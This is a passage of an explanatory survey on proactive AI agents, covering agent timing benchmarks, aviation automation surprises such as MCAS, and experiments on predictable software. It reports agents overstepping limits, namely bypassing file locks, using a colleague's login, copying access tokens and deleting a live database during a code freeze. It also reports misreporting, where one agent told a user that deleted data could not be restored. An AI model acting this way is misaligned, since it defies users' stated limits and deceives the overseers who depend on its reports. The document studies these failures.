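ProAgentBench uses people's decisions to turn to a chatbot as evidence that they wanted help. The agent sees the last five minutes of activity and predicts whether the user is about to turn to a chatbot and, if so, for what. The benchmark also includes similar-looking moments when the user didn't, so an agent can't succeed just by noticing that the user is at work. The published figures imply that about half of the test moments call for help, so an agent that always offered it would have an F1 score of about 67%. With prompts alone, no model scored more than 71.3%. The models were even worse at predicting what the user wanted, and the best identified the right type of request 38.2% of the time. With an organised memory of the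 user's habits, the overall figures were 71.6% for predicting when help was wanted and 39.6% for identifying the type of request.

These labels come from real life, but they only record requests, and somebody who opens a chatbot to ask about a formula may not want an agent to bring it up first. The labels also leave out help that people didn't know to ask for, which Kaur and colleagues consider the most valuable kind. An agent that warned the team about the new budget date would be marked wrong because nobody was about to ask about it.

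Hu and colleagues built ProActEval, a set of 200 scripted scenarios, to test ProAct. Each scenario has a sheet of invented facts and an ordered list of things that a simulated user will want to know. Some of these needs are labelled with the earlier question after which an attentive assistant could foresee them. If the assistant covers a need in advance, the simulated user skips that question. Conversations with ProAct took 6.9 turns on average, compared with 8.1 for an assistant that only answered questions. This shows that preparation can save effort when the next question follows from the last one, but the scenarios were written so that it often does.

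Proactivity-Gym, from Oh and colleagues, also uses simulated users but follows them for seven to ten simulated days, so an agent's action on Monday can affect what happens on Thursday. Each of the ten scenarios has three versions, which differ in how far the user wants the agent to go with particular tasks. The team tested nine models, most of them with several *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 65.1 out of 100 for finding and doing useful work. But it went exactly as far as the user preferred in only 52.4% of cases. It put urgent work first and postponed the rest in 51.7%, while every other model did so in less than 20%. The team ran the main tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Increasing reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol raised its work score from 50.0 to 58.9 but hardly affected how well it respected users'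 preferences.

The most direct method is to have people judge what agents do. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HALO*, where agents work with a fictional person's email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet. The agent must look up evidence to tell whether to help and how far it may go. For example, a database may show that supplies are missing for an upcoming trip, while a separate file determines whether the agent may buy them. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, including cases in which the agent did nothing. The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of all responses.

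| Model | Held back | Too early | Too much | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 69.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 14.6 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.6 | 24.3 | 16.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4 | 25.4 | 19.8 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5 | 26.3 | 14.8 | 51.8 |

The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, and in 61% of these the agent had acted too early or done too much. Help that came too early was almost three times as common as help that came too late. The two best models held back in almost a third of cases, while most of the others rarely did. Qwen3.8-27B never failed to help when it should have, because it almost always did something. But a model also has to hold back in the right cases. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B held back in 20.6% of cases, nearly half of them wrongly, and only 41.5% of its responses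 were acceptable.

HALO also has weaknesses. A language model wrote the scenarios, although people checked them. Only one annotator judged each response, so it is unclear how often a second would have agreed.

### Whether the timing needs a language model

Timing is difficult for large models, so a much smaller one might do as well. Liu and colleagues built a trigger that represents a user's activity as a network. Each event is linked to the files, programs and web pages involved, so several edits to one file appear as connected events instead of separate sentences. The part they trained has 1.16 million adjustable numbers, compared with billions in most language models. It processes each event in 11 milliseconds on a server and also identifies which files or pages the language model should base its suggestion on.

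One study compared triggers, which decide when an agent offers help, using pairs of events. The agent should offer help at one event and need not at the other, and accuracy was how often the trigger gave the first a higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The network model reached 73.8%, and the best language model trained as a trigger reached 66.8%. Adding the network model to 14 different language models raised the F1 scores for suggestions by 16.7 points on average.

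Better timing accounted for less than half of that gain. When the language models had the list of relevant files and the new instructions, adding the trigger improved the score by only 3.2 points. The language models used as triggers were also small. GPT-5.4 came within 3 points of the version with the network model when it decided for itself when to speak and followed similar style instructions. An agent can do without a large language model for timing, which saves a lot of computing, but 73.8% is still far from reliable.

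The team counts about 24% of the test events as requiring a suggestion, but its figures imply that the trigger also fires far too often, at about 81% of events. Frequent firing helps the F1 score because missing a need lowers recall, while correctly staying silent adds nothing.

### Calibration and the choice of threshold

Calibration is how closely an agent's estimates match how often people want help. It is separate from the ability to tell cases apart. If people want help at 20% of checks, an agent that reports 20% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates give it no basis for deciding when to speak. Another agent may rank every case correctly but be poorly calibrated, reporting 99% when it should report 70%.

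Researchers can often correct the second agent without retraining it. Liu and colleagues found their trigger overconfident and applied *temperature scaling*, which pulls all estimates towards 50%. They convert each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divide by a constant (3.27 in their case), and convert the result back to a probability. For example, an estimate of 90% has log-odds of 2.20. Dividing by 3.27 gives 0.67, which converts back to 66%.

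Scaling reduced the average gap between the estimates and the true frequencies from 34 to 23 percentage points. It changed none of the trigger's decisions, because the trigger fires at 50% or more and scaling never moves an estimate across 50%. The effect would have been large with the 80% threshold from the meeting example, where the assistant would move the meeting at its uncorrected estimate of 90% but not at the corrected estimate of 66%.

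A threshold calculated from costs and benefits therefore needs calibrated estimates, while one tuned by trial and error can partly compensate for bad estimates. With uncalibrated estimates, Fu and colleagues got an F1 score of 80.7% using a fixed threshold of 50%, and 46.8% using one calculated only from the costs of errors.

Some systems can be calibrated far better than this trigger. *When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) studies assistive devices that predict a person's next everyday action. Recalibration reduced the mismatch between confidence and actual accuracy about tenfold without changing the accuracy itself. The device acts only when its confidence is above a set threshold, so its designers can choose what error rate to accept. They can't base that choice on calibration alone because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, equally likely mistakes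 can differ in how easy they are to correct.

### Doing more than was asked

Agents also take unrequested actions while carrying out a request, which researchers call *overeagerness*. Most measurements of it come from coding agents, which can change files and run programs.

AI companies report such behaviour in *system cards*, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, quote two of them. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 describes rare attempts to get round a restriction to finish a user's task. OpenAI's card describes GPT-5.6 Sol exceeding a user's authorisation in order to keep a task running, in one case by copying access tokens to another machine to restart a job it had only been asked to keep alive. Both companies found these cases by monitoring large amounts of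 internal use. Lim and Neo quote no rates from either card, and outside researchers lack the data to calculate any.

Lim and Neo therefore built a test that outsiders can run. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one off partway, and had the agent continue it while a language model played both the user and the computer. The same language model then judged only what the agent did after the cut. In one version, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot, changed files anyway in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek made the change and replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

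Some of these edits may not have bothered anyone. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three, because in those the agent had changed only code comments or documents.

How often the agents behaved overeagerly depended more on the situation than on the model. When a file that the agent needed to edit was locked, all three models tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100, perhaps because they took it for a fault. After Lim and Neo added a written rule against editing locked files, two of the models stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. The models used a colleague's login details much less often, in 1 to 6 sessions, though in some sessions the agent never came across the details. Lim and Neo designed all three situations to invite overeager behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary work. About seven in ten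 sessions had the lowest score on a general scale from 1 to 10.

Written limits also made a large difference in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026), a benchmark with 500 scenarios. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never exceeded its permissions when the instructions stated them, but it did so in 17.1% of the scenarios when they didn't. A test that includes the limits therefore measures whether an agent can follow them, and it may be a poor predictor of how the same agent behaves when a user hasn't written any.

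### Good timing and foreseeable timing

All these scores could improve without making agents easier to predict. Suppose two assistants both produce the table of 100 checks above, with 25 offers, 15 of them welcome. Their precision, recall and F1 scores are therefore identical. The first offers help whenever a message mentions a deadline within two days, and the team knows this, so any member who has read the chat can predict what it will do at every check. The second weighs dozens of signals that nobody can see. With no other information, the best anyone can do is guess that it will stay silent every time, which is wrong at 25 of the 100 checks.

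The trigger from Liu and colleagues has a hidden pattern of this sort. It fires at 92% of events in which the software recognises a named item, such as a file or web page, and at 59% of other events. The need for help differs much less, with 26% of the first group and 19% of the second requiring it. A user would be unlikely to guess that mentioning a file makes the agent more likely to speak.

Better judgement prevents some surprises. An agent that no longer offers help too early will startle its user less often, and a user who knows when help would be welcome can expect a very accurate agent to offer it then. But this works only for people who know what the agent is responding to. Even if the assistant always moved a meeting exactly when Marta wanted, Aisha would have to know what Marta wanted to predict the move. Marta herself couldn't foresee a warning about a budget date she hadn't heard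 of.

Some newer tests come closer to scoring whether people would expect an agent's action. Lim and Neo define overeager actions partly as those beyond what a reasonable user would expect, but a language model judges this afterwards from the transcript. *SNARE* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, counts any unrequested change to the files, whether or not the user would have expected it. ProActEval labels needs as predictable, but only in the sense that the agent could predict them. HALO's annotators see the evidence the agent found before they judge its response, but an outsider who receives a new calendar invitation doesn't see that evidence.

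Proactivity-Gym records how far each user wants the agent to go, so it can at least show when an agent departs from that preference. It also uses language models to rate how understandable the agent is, and they gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5, although it matched the user's preference only about half the time. People were less forgiving in a study by Oh and colleagues. When an agent began to ignore a user's preference about how far to go, the 30 participants' trust in it fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, even though its work was correct.

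None of these tests has a person predict what the agent will do before it acts. Proposals for better evaluation don't necessarily include this either. The *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) recommends following users over longer periods and measuring whether help is warranted, comes at the right moment and leaves them feeling in control. An agent could give warranted help at the right moment and still surprise its users.

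HALO's figures suggest that better timing may even make agents harder to predict at first. Grok 4.7 stepped in 96% of the time, so a user who always expected it to would rarely have been wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose responses were acceptable more often, stepped in only 70% of the time. Whether it was actually harder to predict depends on whether its user could have told when it would stay silent, which HALO's annotators weren't asked to do.

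## Automation surprise: when a machine does what its operator did not expect

In the early 1990s, aviation researchers asked people to predict what a machine would do next, which the tests of AI agents don't do. By then, airliners had computers that could fly most of a route on their own. Accident rates were falling, but experienced pilots kept reporting that their aircraft did things they hadn't expected, and a few of these surprises ended in crashes.

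### What pilots asked

The researcher Earl Wiener listed the three questions pilots most often asked about a highly automated cockpit: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods (1993) repeat his list in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* and add a fourth question, how the crew got into the present mode. A *mode* is a setting that determines how a machine responds, so the same button or number can have different effects in different modes.

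In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) take the term *automation surprise* from a chapter they wrote with Charles Billings. The term covers cases in which the automatic flight system surprises a crew by what it does or fails to do. The meeting assistant that warns of ten clashes and misses the eleventh would therefore count as an example.

An automation surprise usually begins well before the crew notices it, when they mistype a setting or the system changes mode. From then on, the pilots are wrong about what the system will do. Although the displays often contain enough information to correct them, Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly discovered the mistake from the aircraft's behavior, such as when it flew past the point where it should have started to descend. By then they might have little time to recover.

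According to Woods and Sarter, a machine is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, they have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing and will do. A proactive agent meets the first condition by definition.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

To find gaps in pilots' mental models, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown such aircraft on regular routes and averaged 1,011 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. During the hour-long flight, an instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and asked questions at quiet moments.

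Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. Unusual situations were much harder. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle returns the engines to take-off power even after the pilot pulls the levers back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

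The pilots also had to predict which modes the display would show during take-off. Only five named both important ones, and three couldn't name any. Five knew at what altitude the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available. Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode, which they might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft, and three knew all three ways.

Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees couldn't program a descent to avoid traffic, whereas all 14 experienced pilots could. Yet experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge that ordinary flights had never exposed. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. People can use a few familiar functions for years without finding out that they misunderstand the rest.

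Sarter and Woods chose situations likely to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often surprises happen on ordinary flights. But they do show that using a machine successfully is poor evidence that a person can predict what it will do. A team that has worked happily with an assistant for months may be just as unprepared for its first unusual action.

### The wrong mode and the unexpected mode

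A *mode error* happens when someone gives a machine an instruction that would be right if the machine were in a different mode. One probably caused the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992. *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the crash, explains how the error could have happened.

Pilots of the A320 could set a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed. Both settings shared one knob and one small window, and pilots pushed a button to switch between them. The captain had told the first officer that the approach required an angle of 3.3 degrees. In angle mode, the window would have shown "-3.3". In vertical speed mode, it showed hundreds of feet per minute, so "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at that rate, which was four times the reference value according to the official findings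 reproduced by the FAA (2022). It hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, and 87 people died.

The investigators considered a mode error quite probable but could not prove it. They also criticised the two pilots' poor communication, and the aircraft had no system to warn of approaching ground. The display was accurate, but only a decimal point and a small mode label distinguished the setting for a normal descent from the one for a fatal descent. Airbus later changed the display to show "-3300" for vertical speed.

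At Bangalore in 1990, the crew of another A320 got into a mode that they had not meant to select. Sarter and Woods reconstruct the sequence:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude that the crew had set, and the system began to level off.
2. The pilot, probably unaware of this, selected a lower altitude.
3. A new altitude selected during levelling-off put the system into a mode called *open descent*.
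4. The engines went to idle. To keep up its speed without power, the aircraft descended steeply, and the system ignored the altitude limits programmed for the approach.
5. The crew realised what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

Here the pilot gave an instruction other than to change mode, but some mode changes happen without any new input. In the 737 simulator, if a pilot asks for too steep a climb, the system leaves the chosen mode to keep the aircraft at a safe speed. This unrequested help is very useful, yet 11 of the 20 pilots couldn't say what would happen.

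### Norman's case for better feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argues that the fault in cockpits was poor feedback rather than too much automation.

In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected the resulting pull to the right until it could no longer do so, which left the crew too little time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, an autopilot balanced an aircraft that was losing fuel from one wing, and the crew discovered the loss only because the second officer noticed an odd reading on a fuel gauge.

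Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. Both arrangements relieve the captain of the work, but the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and somebody would have looked for the reason. The autopilot gave no such report.

Norman describes a 1979 crash in which nobody was relying on an autopilot to show that automation isn't essential to the problem. The captain became incapacitated during the landing. The first officer made the required calls and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered, so the silence didn't seem alarming.

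Better feedback takes more than displaying the facts, because operators can miss what is displayed. During the fuel leak, the autopilot had turned the control wheel in view of all three crew members. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a simulator, and the second officer again missed the turned wheel, despite having read the original report. Sarter and Woods saw something similar when they switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator vanished from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

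Norman also argued against adding more alarms, because an alarm with one fixed threshold goes off too often and people come to resent it. He wanted a machine to comment on its work as a good colleague does, but admitted that nobody knew how to build such a machine. Language models have removed part of this difficulty, since a calendar assistant can now easily write, "I have moved four meetings this week, and I usually move one." The assistant still has to choose the few remarks worth reading and make sure they are true.

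Feedback also has a limit that Norman's cases don't show. It can warn a crew of trouble by showing that the autopilot is correcting more than usual, but it can't prepare them for an action the machine takes suddenly and for the first time. It also doesn't help people who aren't paying attention. In a later essay, Norman argues that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly everything, because its supervisors become complacent.

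### Predictability within a team

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* that people can work together only if they agree to do so, can predict and redirect one another, and maintain a shared understanding of the situation. They need to predict each other because nobody can plan their own part without knowing roughly what the others will do. For example, Aisha can't promise a client an hour on Wednesday unless she knows whether the team's meeting will still be at two.

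People who have worked together for years can predict each other because they know each other's habits. Organisations with high staff turnover use written procedures instead, so that newcomers can predict colleagues they have never met. Aisha's position is closer to a newcomer's, so a stated rule will help her more than consistent behaviour that only Jonas has seen.

Predictability has to be mutual, so an agent must also predict people. The methods for deciding when to step in, from Lumière onwards, are attempts to do this. But Klein and colleagues warn that the more a system adapts to its operator, the harder it becomes for the operator to adapt to the system. If an assistant learns that Jonas ignores messages before ten and starts resolving early clashes without asking, it has become better at predicting him, but its own behaviour is now harder for him to predict.

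Klein and colleagues argue this from experience and do not measure how much predictability a team needs. They ask only that an agent be "reasonably predictable", and people cope with exceptions if somebody signals them. In one of their examples, a driver rushing someone to hospital turns on the emergency lights to warn other drivers not to rely on the usual rules. An agent could likewise announce when it is about to do something for the first time, provided it keeps a reliable record of its past actions.

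### Rushby's search for disagreements

A simulator can reveal a surprise only if somebody happens to trigger it. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a way to search for surprises automatically. He describes both the machine and the pilot's mental model as *state machines*, which list the conditions something can be in and the events that move it from one condition to another. A program then runs the two side by side through every possible sequence of events and reports any point where they differ.

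Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 crews flew simulated DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed a function called *altitude capture* that should stop the climb there. Shortly after passing 4,000 feet, the autopilot began levelling off and disarmed altitude capture, because the function had now been triggered. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed. This cancelled the levelling-off, and with altitude capture disarmed, nothing was left to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, in airspace that might have been assigned to another flight.

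Rushby's model of the autopilot needs only two variables. The *pitch mode* can be vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off or altitude hold, and capture is either armed or not. Speeds and exact altitudes are left out because they don't affect the changes of mode. The mental model is simpler still. The pilot believes that capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot switches it off. The two models agree as long as this condition holds:

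pilot expects the climb to stop = (capture is armed OR pitch mode is levelling off).

The search program, Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), found a sequence that breaks the condition in 0.24 seconds.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Autopilot will stop the climb | Pilot expects it to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
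| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

In the third row, the pilot's mental model of the system lacks the levelling-off mode, but the pilot still correctly predicts what the system will do. The omission matters only once the pilot adjusts the vertical speed.

The obvious repair is to keep capture armed until the aircraft has reached the altitude and begun to hold it. Rushby made this change, which other researchers had proposed earlier, and ran the search again. This time it found that if the pilot pressed "altitude hold" during the climb, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture although the pilot expected it to stay armed. Rushby removed that effect, and the program found another disagreement. A second press of the capture button normally switches capture off, but if levelling-off had already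 started, the aircraft kept levelling off. After Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during levelling-off, the program checked all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

Rushby then added to the model a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether capture was armed could change at any moment, and a light that was on whenever capture was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, no action led to a surprise. With a model like this, a designer can test Norman's point about feedback before anyone builds the cockpit.

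The method can be thorough because it uses simplified models. Rushby didn't know whether the model matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and based the pilot's mental model on plausible beliefs rather than interviews. A pilot with different beliefs could still be surprised. The method also doesn't predict whether a tired pilot will look at the light. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) extend the method by combining it with simulations of pilots and aircraft. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) apply it to systems that share control with a driver, and find 52 transitions in which the interface could leave the driver unclear about the system's state.

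### MCAS

Rushby's example also shows why designers are tempted to leave things out of a manual. A pilot does not need to know about a mode as long as it never changes the result of the pilot's actions. Boeing relied on a similar assumption for the 737 MAX.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply into the airflow. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, and pilots had no switch to turn it on. Each push could last almost ten seconds. A pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could push again five seconds after the pilot released them. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In its final report in September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the company had concealed the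 system's existence from pilots.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The captain countered it many times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 final report that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond.

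Boeing had expected pilots to treat any unwanted push as a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and to cut the power to the motor. This expectation had some basis, because the crew of the same aircraft had done so the day before and landed safely. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The pilots had to find a fault in a system they had never heard of while several warnings indicated other problems.

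Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew cut the power to the motor but couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. The power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Earlier disclosure would have given the Lion Air crew a better chance, but the second crash shows that people also need a workable way to stop an automated action, even when they know it might happen.

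### A deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit and posting publicly about the work. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

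All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions are present. The agent took a step that nobody had asked for. Lemkin's mental model had a gap, because Lemkin treated the freeze as a setting when it was only a sentence in the agent's instructions and didn't change the agent's access to the database. The feedback was worse than weak, because Lemkin first had to rely on the agent for an explanation. A pilot's fuel gauge, by contrast, gives a reading that doesn't depend on what the autopilot reports. A log kept by separate software would be closer to the gauge.

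Rushby's method would have found this gap. The machine can be modeled with two variables, whether a freeze is in force and whether the agent can write to the live database. In the user's mental model, declaring a freeze makes writing impossible, but in the actual system it changes only the first variable. The search would find the two models in disagreement after two events, "user declares freeze" and "agent deletes data". Replit's remedy amounts to changing the machine to fit the user's model better, as Rushby did with the autopilot.

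But the search succeeds here only because it ignores how the agent chooses its actions. Rushby could list everything the autopilot might do, and programs like Murφ routinely check tens of millions of states. A language model builds commands from small pieces of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, a 20-piece command can take 50,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁴. Most would be nonsense, but the rest are still too many to check, and the effect of each also depends on the files it touches. If a researcher let the agent issue any command, the search would immediately find a disagreement. The result would be correct but nearly useless, because it wouldn't show whether the agent does such a thing every day or once in a million sessions.

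The cause of the surprise differs too. Woods and Sarter report that designers whose systems confused pilots could often reply that the system had "performed as designed". Engineers had written the rule that disarmed altitude capture, and a pilot who learned it could rely on it on the next flight. Nobody at Replit wrote a rule to delete live data during a freeze, so the deletion surprised the company as well as its customer, Lemkin, who had no rule to learn. Newer agents can also break written limits, as one model did in Lim and Neo's test with locked files.

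The parts of an agent that can be listed are its permissions, such as which databases it can write to or which meetings it can move. For these, a search like Rushby's could show that no sequence of events lets the calendar assistant move a meeting with an outside guest. It might also find an awkward case, such as a client who is missing from the guest list because somebody invited them by telephone. But Aisha can't use the search to predict which of two internal meetings the assistant will move when it is permitted to move either. She could try to learn this from experience, as pilots do, but Sarter and Woods's experienced pilots still had gaps in their understanding after an average of a thousand hours, even though their cockpits' rules didn't change between flights.

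## What experiments show about unrequested help and predictable software

The case for predictable machines is strong in a cockpit, where an unexpected action can kill people. But a surprise in an office program may waste only a few seconds, so people might do better with software that is right more often, even if they can't predict what it will do.

### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated this at two conferences in early 1997. The magazine *interactions* printed excerpts late that year as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

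Shneiderman argued for *direct manipulation*, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect at once and can reverse it. In his FilmFinder program, each film is a dot on a chart, and moving a slider removes the films that are too long. Nothing changes unless the user changes it, so users can predict the results of their actions. Shneiderman thought this feeling of control allowed them to take responsibility for their decisions.

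He also had an answer to the problem that people may not know what to ask for. When his group plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders, the chart showed odd lines that turned out to come from drug raids, when police had brought in many people on one day. He doubted anyone could have programmed an agent to look for every such pattern, but people noticed this one as soon as they saw the data.

Maes replied that computers had become too complex for people to control everything themselves. Twenty years earlier, every file was where its user had put it, but the web changed constantly and many of its users had no training. People with too much to do have to delegate. A car owner doesn't mind how the mechanic works as long as the car gets fixed. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A user could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9 and sell within two months,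 and Kasbah then negotiated with buyers by itself. The user couldn't predict the exact price but knew the range, which is probably all most people selling an old CD need to know.

By the end of their debate, Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than its title suggests. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, as long as users could still predict what the software would do. Maes agreed that users must understand what an agent does and be able to bypass it. She had also chosen uses in which a mistake would do little harm, such as recommending web pages, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman closed by urging researchers to stop arguing about which interfaces felt natural and to measure how well people did with them.

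### Menus that rearrange themselves

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) had 27 students choose items from menus with four places at the top for quick access. In the static version, the researchers picked the best four items for the task, and these never changed. In the adaptive version, the software kept replacing the four with items the student had used often or recently. In the adaptable version, the students picked the four themselves.

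The researchers based the task on 20 weeks of an office administrator's work in Microsoft Word. They replaced the commands with unrelated words, such as city names, so that experience with Word wouldn't help. With each version, the students made the same 200 choices twice and could customise the adaptable menu between the two rounds.

In the second round, students averaged 307 seconds with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. The software's unrequested rearrangements added about an eighth of a second per choice compared with the static menu. Among the 22 students who had customised their menus to suit the task, the adaptable version was as fast as the static one, even though the researchers had designed the static menu knowing which items the task would need.

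However, these times exclude the customising itself, which took an average of 142 seconds. The 22 students saved about 26 seconds per round compared with the adaptive menu, and one round corresponded to roughly four weeks of the administrator's work. At that rate, the administrator would need about five months to recover the time spent customising.

Fifteen students preferred the adaptable menu, eight preferred the adaptive one, and only four preferred the static one, even though the static menu was the fastest or tied for fastest. Fifteen students called the adaptive menu the most frustrating, and six complained in their comments that it was inconsistent.

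Four of the five students who didn't customise properly had started with the adaptable version, before they had seen a menu with useful items at the top. They could easily have improved the menu but apparently didn't see why they should. This is a small example of the problem Kaur and colleagues describe, since people can't ask for help whose value they haven't seen. Findlater and McGrenere suggest a compromise in which the software occasionally proposes a change and the user decides whether to accept it.

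Their experiment can't show why the adaptive menu was slow, because its top items were both hard to anticipate and sometimes wrong. Other experiments suggested that accuracy mattered. In *An empirical assessment of adaptation techniques*, Tsandilas and Schraefel (2005) found that how much adaptation helped or hurt depended on the accuracy of the software's suggestions. In *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006), people worked faster with adaptive interfaces that were right 70% of the time than with ones that were right 30%.

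### Accuracy and predictability, varied separately

Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) studied predictability and accuracy separately in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. They gave 23 people a modified version of Word with an extra toolbar of eight buttons. The screen showed a picture of a button, and the participant had to find and click that button on the extra toolbar or in its usual menu.

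In the predictable version, the toolbar held the eight buttons that the participant had used most recently, a rule that most people worked out. In the unpredictable version, buttons came and went at random, but the researchers made sure the right button was there equally often. They tested each version at two levels of accuracy, with the right button on the toolbar 50% or 70% of the time. They expected predictability to affect people's satisfaction and their use of the toolbar more than accuracy would.

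| Toolbar | Time for the task (seconds) | Used when it held the right button | "In control" (out of 7) | "Frustrating" (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 | 69% | 3.19 | 4.23 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 | 73% | 4.41 | 3.50 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 | 89% | 4.27 | 2.55 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 | 84% | 5.05 | 2.73 |

Accuracy had the stronger effect. Raising it from 50% to 70% saved about 20 seconds, a tenth of the total time, while predictability made no significant difference to speed. People also found the random toolbar with 70% accuracy more useful and less frustrating than the predictable one with 50%. Predictability did make people feel more in control, about as much as the higher accuracy did.

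This is the best direct evidence against giving up accuracy for predictability, but the toolbar's unpredictability could do little harm. The toolbar only copied buttons, and the originals stayed in their usual menus. If it didn't have the right button, the participant lost only the time it took to glance at it before using the familiar menu. Most of the program therefore stayed predictable, as Shneiderman had wanted. A calendar assistant that moves a meeting doesn't leave the original in place. To be comparable to the toolbar, it would have to list suggested changes beside a calendar that only people could edit.

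Even here, predictability seems to have saved some effort. The researchers tracked the eyes of 16 participants during additional tasks. With the random toolbar, people looked at it first and failed to find the button 41% of the time, about what one would expect if they always checked it. With the predictable toolbar, the figure was 34%, so they had probably learned to skip some useless glances, though the sample was too small to be sure.

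The size of each change also matters. The experiment compared a large gain in accuracy, 20 percentage points, with a change from random behaviour to a simple rule. A gain of two points might well have been worth less than the rule. Gajos and colleagues left open how much extra accuracy would make up for a given loss of predictability, and the answer surely depends on the consequences of a wrong guess.

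### Living with the Nest thermostat

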